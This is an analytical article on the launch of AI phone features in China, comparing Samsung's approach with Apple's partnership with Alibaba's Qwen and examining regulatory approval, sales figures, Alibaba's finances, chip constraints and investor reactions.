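Outside China, Samsung lets people choose between Bixby, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. It has promoted this choice as a strength, for instance in *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026). Its Chinese advertising mentions only Bixby. Samsung chooses the models behind Bixby, and phone owners may not know which company's model is answering them.

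Chinese iPhone users get a more visible choice than Samsung users, because they can leave Qwen off and the phone asks before sending it anything. They can't replace Qwen with Doubao or DeepSeek. On either phone, users can install another company's chatbot as an ordinary app.

A footnote in another Samsung advertisement, 中华网's *三星Galaxy Z Fold8为何是用户探索喜爱内容的理想之选？* (2026), says that different terms may apply to third-party AI features, but it does not list those features or explain what data their suppliers receive. Someone who gives Bixby a contract to summarise therefore learns less from Samsung's advertising than an iPhone user does from Apple's permission prompt, which at least names Qwen.

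Samsung also has much less at stake in China than Apple. It was the world's largest phone maker in the second quarter of 2026, with 62.7 million phones and a 22.6% share, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by 郝鑫. But its share in China fell to around 1% in the late 2010s, and it has been a minor brand there since. Its August sales announcement, 中华网's *新形态，全新展开 三星Galaxy Z Fold8 Ultra|Z Fold8|Z Flip8正式开售* (2026), reported waits of one to three weeks or more for some of the new foldables. This could mean that demand was strong or that Samsung had sent few phones to China.

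### Why Samsung was so much earlier

Apple Intelligence's planned release in China comes about 35 months after Samsung's first AI phone there. Nine of those months have nothing to do with China, because Apple Intelligence didn't reach American users until October 2024. Samsung's co-chief executive has credited the company's lead in mobile AI to preparing earlier than others, according to *三星发力AI战略,或与多家AI公司建立合作* (青山, 2026). Earlier preparation may explain the nine months, but not the other 26, when Apple already had a working product elsewhere.

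Samsung's use of a Chinese model that was already publicly available best explains most of the remaining gap. BW Businessworld noted that Baidu had launched its Ernie chatbot in August 2023, five months before the S24 arrived. The CAC official who spoke to the Financial Times in 2024 said that device makers using an approved Chinese model could expect a simple process.

However, a Chinese partner alone was not enough. Apple also worked with Baidu in 2024, and Alibaba had apparently registered Qwen in 2023. Apple's plan with Baidu reportedly ran into trouble because the answers were poor and Baidu wanted to keep users' requests. Apple then planned to run its own model on the phone, which required the regulator to approve a foreign company's model.

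Samsung may have been less demanding than Apple. It released features based on Ernie at the start of 2024, while Apple's engineers were still struggling with Baidu's models at the end of that year. But Samsung's tasks, such as summarising a note, were easier than Apple's, such as recommending a restaurant that suits the user's location and plans. Samsung's agreement with Baidu is not public, so there is no evidence that Samsung accepted the data terms Apple refused.

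The timing of the rules probably helped Samsung too. The CAC published no separate registrations for on-device phone services until July 2026, and by then Samsung had been offering AI features for two and a half years. Samsung may have relied on Baidu's registration, perhaps through the lighter procedure for services that use a registered model. The CAC dated both Samsung's and Apple's registrations 8 July, so 零态LT was wrong to write that Samsung had registered long before Apple.

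Samsung is South Korean, so the trade dispute between China and the United States threatened it less. This may have mattered in 2025, when the dispute reportedly held up Apple's application, but it can't explain Samsung's start in January 2024, before Apple had announced Apple Intelligence. The shared registration date doesn't suggest that the CAC favoured Samsung either, though it would if Samsung had applied much later than Apple.

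Samsung's small market share is a weaker explanation. A mistake on its phones would have affected fewer people, which might have made both Samsung and the regulator less cautious. But Apple had far more sales to protect, so it had a stronger reason to hurry. No source reports that market share influenced either company's timing.

Samsung's new foldables went on sale in China 30 days after the shared registration date, while Apple planned its release for more than five months after it. Samsung could build the AI models into phones it had not yet sold, but Apple was adding a service to existing iPhones, so it had to renew their network permits and wait for a suitable iOS update. The last part of Apple's delay therefore had much to do with how it chose to launch, and not only with the CAC.

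### Was Apple the "first foreign company"?

Reuters reported in August 2026, in the article that AsiaOne republished, that Apple was the first foreign company to win Beijing's approval for its own AI model. The article did not mention Samsung, whose registration has the same date as Apple's, so whether the claim is accurate depends on what Samsung registered.

If Samsung registered a service built only on MiniCPM and Ernie, it had approval to offer Chinese companies' models under a Samsung name, and Reuters was right. The reports about ModelBest support this reading.

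But Samsung also develops AI models. Samsung's *The Learning Curve, Part 4* (2024) describes how its research centres in China helped develop the language abilities of Galaxy AI, which can translate offline on the phone. MiniCPM's reported tasks do not include live translation, so one of Samsung's own models may do that on Chinese phones. If the registration covers such a model, Samsung and Apple received approval on the same day.

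The claim is also very broad, because it covers foreign companies in every industry, and the CAC had registered hundreds of AI services before July 2026. A safer claim is that Apple and Samsung were the first foreign phone makers on the CAC's list of on-device services and that, of the two, only Apple is reported to have trained a large language model specifically for China.

### Chinese phone makers

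Chinese phone makers also have to register their services, but they don't have the added problem of a foreign model. They can build their own model, use another company's or combine the two. Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi have relied largely on models they developed themselves, according to Cheng, although Huawei has also used DeepSeek's. ZTE's Nubia brand uses Doubao. 零态LT wrote in July that Huawei's assistant could already draw on the user's calendar, contacts and photos, and that some Chinese phones could order a takeaway from a single spoken request. Apple needs Siri AI for much of this abroad, and the Chinese release doesn't include it. Chinese assistants have limits too. Caixin reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had restricted what Doubao's phone assistant could do in financial apps and games.

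## What the partnership is worth to Apple and Alibaba

The financial terms of the partnership are not public. Xinhua's report of the October announcement mentions no payment between the companies. Apple's other deals are only a rough guide, because Apple has reportedly both paid partners and been paid by them.

| Arrangement | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini technology in Apple's own models | Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year |
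| ChatGPT in Apple Intelligence | Apple pays OpenAI no cash |
| Baidu's Ernie, in the abandoned plan of 2024 | Apple was to pay Baidu a fee and the cost of adapting the model |
| Google as the default search engine in Apple's browser | Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 |

Bloomberg reported the first figure in November 2025, while the companies were still completing the deal. In June 2024, it had reported that OpenAI's reward would be access to Apple's customers. The search figure comes from documents in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

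Qwen has the same role as ChatGPT, so a deal without a fee is plausible. But Alibaba reportedly also helped Apple train a model for China, and companies normally charge for such work. Apple could be paying for the training but not for Qwen's answers. If Apple does pay, the sum is probably well below what it planned to pay Google, because Google's technology went into Apple's models worldwide, while Qwen is an optional feature in one country.

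### Apple's sales in China without the features

Apple took in $17.54 billion in Greater China in the quarter ending 26 September 2026, about 15% of its total revenue, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). Greater China includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as the mainland. The table combines Apple's quarterly results with estimates of phone shipments for the first half of 2026.

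| Quarter ending | Apple in China | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Revenue of $16.0 billion | Down 2% |
| June 2025 | Revenue of $15.4 billion | Up 4% |
| September 2025 | Revenue of $14.5 billion | Down 4% |
| December 2025 | Revenue of $25.5 billion | Up 38% |
| March 2026 | Phone shipments | Fastest growth of the six largest brands |
| June 2026 | Phone shipments | Up 24.4% |
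| September 2026 | Revenue of $17.5 billion | Up 21% |

The March 2026 entry comes from the research firm Counterpoint, which found that the whole Chinese market shrank by 4% that quarter, as MacRumors reported. The June figure comes from *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026). Counterpoint put Apple's share of Chinese phone shipments at about a fifth in the last quarter of 2025. That quarter is always a strong one for Apple because new iPhones go on sale in September.

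### Did the missing features cost Apple sales?

In an August 2026 article that AsiaOne republished, Reuters wrote that the absence of AI features "had been cited as a factor weighing on sales", but did not name anyone who had said so.

There was some evidence for this view in early 2025. Apple's revenue in Greater China fell 11% in the last quarter of 2024, just as Apple Intelligence was reaching other countries. In January, Tim Cook told investors that the iPhone 16 had done better in markets with Apple Intelligence than in those without it. But iPhones in the European Union also lacked Apple Intelligence, so the comparison was not only about China. It also did not show that the features caused the difference, since Huawei's revival and weak consumer spending could also have held back sales in China.

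The rest of the 2024 decline fits the theory less well. The research firm Canalys estimated that Apple's shipments in China fell 17% over the whole year, enough for Vivo to overtake it for first place. Apple Intelligence wasn't available anywhere for most of that year. Chinese rivals already had AI features that might have attracted buyers, but the delay in bringing Apple's features to China can't explain losses before the American launch.

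A year later, Cook's comparison gave the opposite result. In the last quarter of 2025, Apple's revenue rose 38% in Greater China and 16% overall, although Apple Intelligence was still unavailable on the mainland. For the September 2026 quarter, 凤凰网科技's *苹果新CEO上任后首份财报* (2026) gives total revenue of $114.5 billion, up from $102.5 billion a year before. Revenue outside Greater China rose about 10%, from $88.0 billion to $96.9 billion. Greater China, where most customers had no Apple Intelligence, grew about twice as fast.

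The 21% rise in sales shows that iPhones can sell well in China without AI. Sales might still have grown more with the features, by 25% for example. Apple was also growing from a weak year, and Counterpoint estimated that phone shipments in China fell 10% in the September quarter, to a 14-year low. Expensive memory chips had led Apple's Chinese rivals to plan more cautiously and favour their more profitable models, according to 观察者网's *苹果最新财报* (2026). The memory shortage is not evidence of how much buyers want a better Siri.

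Analysts had expected $18.75 billion in revenue from Greater China, and Apple fell about 6% short, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026). The shortfall is hard to blame on the missing AI features, because analysts already knew they were missing when they made their forecasts.

### What the features could add for Apple

Apple Intelligence is free, so Apple earns nothing directly when an iPhone 16 owner installs the December update. Apple benefits if the features persuade people to buy a new iPhone or keep them from switching to Huawei. Owners of an iPhone 14 or a standard iPhone 15 have to replace their phones to use any of the features.

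Even a small increase in sales would be valuable to Apple. An extra 1% of revenue in Greater China would have been about $175 million in the September 2026 quarter. Apple's company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 47.9%. At that margin, the extra sales would have added about $84 million in gross profit.

零态LT argued in July that AI had gone from a bonus to a requirement for Chinese phone buyers, but it gave no survey or sales data, and Apple's results that year suggest otherwise. An industry analyst quoted in *Apple's China revenue jumps 21% to record high* (Ma and Wang, 2026) made the more modest claim that a sharper AI strategy could help Apple do even better. In the same article, John Ternus, who took over from Cook as chief executive in September, attributed the sales growth mainly to the iPhone and the Mac. The article also reported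 mounting complaints about the folding iPhone Duo. A disappointing phone could easily cost Apple more than the AI features bring in.

The features also carry a risk for Apple. According to 零态LT, Apple's 2025 annual report listed harmful output and copyright disputes among the dangers of AI. 零态LT concluded that Apple would take the blame for anything Qwen got wrong on an iPhone. Chinese law probably makes Alibaba responsible too, but customers would complain to Apple first because it sold them the phone.

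### How far Qwen is behind

Alibaba has more to gain from a new source of users because its app is further behind its main rivals than user totals show. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) gives the latest user totals for individual apps, from the first half of 2026. 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) reports newer figures on how often people open each app, from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use.

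| App | Monthly users, first half of 2026 | Uses per user, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 72.0 |
| Qwen | 167 million | Under 20 |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 65.9 |

Multiplying the two columns, which cover different periods, gives a rough monthly total of about 27.5 billion uses for Doubao, 8.6 billion for DeepSeek and less than 3.4 billion for Qwen. Qwen has more users than DeepSeek, but most of them use it only occasionally, so its total use is less than half of DeepSeek's.

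In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Alibaba gave a much higher number, saying that "Qwen's consumer interface" had passed 300 million monthly users, as quoted by 24/7 Wall St. The phrase may cover more than the app, such as Qwen inside Alibaba's other services. Some of those users may also have left. Alibaba spent heavily to promote the app at the start of 2026 and then moved its attention elsewhere, according to 定焦One's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026). QuestMobile measures all three apps the same way, so its count is better for comparing Qwen with its rivals.

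Qwen's market is growing quickly. General AI assistants had 1.157 billion users in September, 44% more than a year before, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026).

### What a place in the iPhone could add

A chatbot app depends on people remembering to open it. On an iPhone, Siri can offer Qwen when someone asks a question Siri can't answer, and the Compose button is there when someone is already writing. This suits a product whose users rarely return on their own initiative. No other chatbot can appear in either place unless Apple allows it.

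Qwen also gains accounts, because people have to sign in. Some will go on to use the Qwen app, where Alibaba can sell them goods through Taobao or travel bookings. QuestMobile thought the winners in the competition for AI users were self-contained apps and built-in system assistants that could complete a task. Qwen in Siri is only partly the second kind, because users have to finish a purchase in Alibaba's app.

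零态LT expected much more. It described hundreds of millions of well-off iPhone users and suggested that daily requests to Qwen could rise from tens of millions to a billion or more. That assumes every iPhone in China is compatible and every owner is interested. If instead 100 million people had a suitable iPhone, a quarter of them turned Qwen on, and each sent it three requests a day, Qwen would get 75 million requests a day. To reach a billion, all 100 million owners would have to send ten requests a day.

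These numbers are invented to illustrate which quantities matter. The share of owners who turn Qwen on is probably the most uncertain, because the feature is off by default and requires a sign-in.

The column seems to exaggerate when it calls the iPhone a lifeline for Alibaba's consumer business, a claim it based partly on Tencent's reported plan to put an AI agent into WeChat. 定焦One describes how, by the end of March, Alibaba had already shifted its emphasis from winning users for the app to selling computing and model use to businesses. For that business, the iPhone deal may be most useful as a reference, because companies choosing an AI supplier can see that Apple examined several Chinese models and picked Alibaba's.

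### Who pays for the answers

Alibaba has to supply the processors and electricity for every question that Siri passes to Qwen. The cost of running a trained model to answer requests, which is called inference, rises with the number of questions.

Citi saw the partnership as good news for Alibaba because more use of Qwen could bring more inference work to its cloud, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Plans China Qwen Tests as Citi Keeps Alibaba Buy Rating* (2026). The value of that work depends on who pays for it. Alibaba would earn revenue from each request if Apple pays by the request, but if nobody pays, Alibaba would have to recover the expense later through shopping or subscriptions.

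Alibaba's accounts could make it hard to see whether iPhone use earns the company money. Its cloud division sells computing to outside customers and also supplies the Alibaba unit that develops and runs Qwen. If Alibaba answers an iPhone user's question without being paid, the cloud division's revenue could still rise, while the Qwen unit's loss grows. For Alibaba as a whole, the charge between the two units would cancel out, leaving only the cost of the hardware and power.

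Both parts of the business are already growing fast. The main figures for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026 come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Dollar amounts use a rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing revenue | 61.0 billion yuan ($9.1 billion) | Up 53% |
| Part of that from AI products | 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) | More than doubled |
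| Revenue of the unit that runs Qwen | 4.4 billion yuan ($0.7 billion) | Up 51% |
| Adjusted loss of that unit | 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) | About three times as large |
| Capital spending | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | Up 60% |
| Free cash flow | Outflow of 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) | Larger outflow |

The unit that runs Qwen lost about 2.4 yuan for every yuan it took in during the quarter. Alibaba said the loss grew because of investment in AI and the inference costs of the Qwen app. The Apple partnership did not affect these results, because the quarter ended five weeks before the developer test began.

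iPhone requests would probably add only a little to that loss. At an assumed cost of 0.01 yuan each, the 75 million daily requests in the example would cost about 270 million yuan a year ($41 million). At 0.10 yuan, they would cost 2.7 billion ($410 million). Four quarters like the last one would mean a loss of 42 billion yuan, so the iPhone would add less than 1% in the first case and about 6.5% in the second. Photos, long documents and generated pictures cost more to process than short questions, which makes the mix of requests important too.

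### A shortage of chips

US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China also limit Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in November that new export controls on computing power would affect the company's products and services in 2027. He forecast cloud growth of 30% to 45% for the following year. The earlier target was 50%, according to 定焦One, and Alibaba may also lower its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

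While chips are scarce, a free answer on an iPhone can cost Alibaba more than the electricity, because the same processor could have served a paying customer. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reported that the cloud division's revenue from outside customers rose 64% in the September quarter. Alibaba could reduce this cost by sending most iPhone questions to a smaller model or by limiting how many each person can ask.

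Alibaba is trying to replace the missing chips with its own. In August 2026, its chip subsidiary T-Head (平头哥) began offering clusters of Zhenwu M890 processors that can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Mass production of the next chip, the V900, should start in early 2027, and Alibaba says it has three times the M890's computing power.

定焦One reports that the next generation of Qwen is already training on T-Head chips. Until now, Chinese AI companies have usually trained their models on foreign chips and used Chinese ones for inference. Answering iPhone requests is inference, so export controls threaten it less directly than they threaten the development of new models. But Alibaba still needs enough chips of either kind, and they are getting more expensive. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) gives higher component prices as one reason the company is spending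 so much.

Wu expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and free cash flow to turn positive after that. Alibaba's finance chief, Xu Hong, promised to invest prudently and reach that point as soon as possible, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. A large volume of unpaid iPhone requests would come while the company's finances are most strained.

### How investors reacted

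Alibaba's shares gained as much as 8.6% in intraday trading in February 2025, after The Information reported that Apple was working with the company. In July 2026, when the CAC registered Apple Intelligence, Alibaba's US-listed shares were up about 4% before the market opened. The February rise came during a rally in Chinese technology shares that DeepSeek's success had set off, so some of it might have happened anyway.

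Still, the 4% rise in July was large compared with any likely fee. 定焦One puts Alibaba's value at roughly HK$1 trillion, so 4% is HK$40 billion, or about $5 billion, which is five years of what Apple reportedly planned to pay Google. If the partnership caused the rise, investors were probably valuing Apple's choice as an endorsement of Qwen, or the customers it might bring, more than a payment from Apple.

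The October announcement came on a Saturday, and trading on the next Monday, 2 November, is hard to interpret because Apple was due to report its results that evening. Apple's shares fell 1.83% that day. After the report, they rose slightly and then fell as much as 4%, with the shortfall in China among the disappointments. EconoTimes reported a 2.54% rise in an Alibaba-linked contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading platform, but that contract is a bet on Alibaba's share price, not the share itself.

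Other news soon mattered more to Alibaba's share price. On 19 November its US shares rose more than 3% before the market opened because its profits had beaten expectations, but the shares closed down 1.26% after Wu lowered the forecast for cloud growth.
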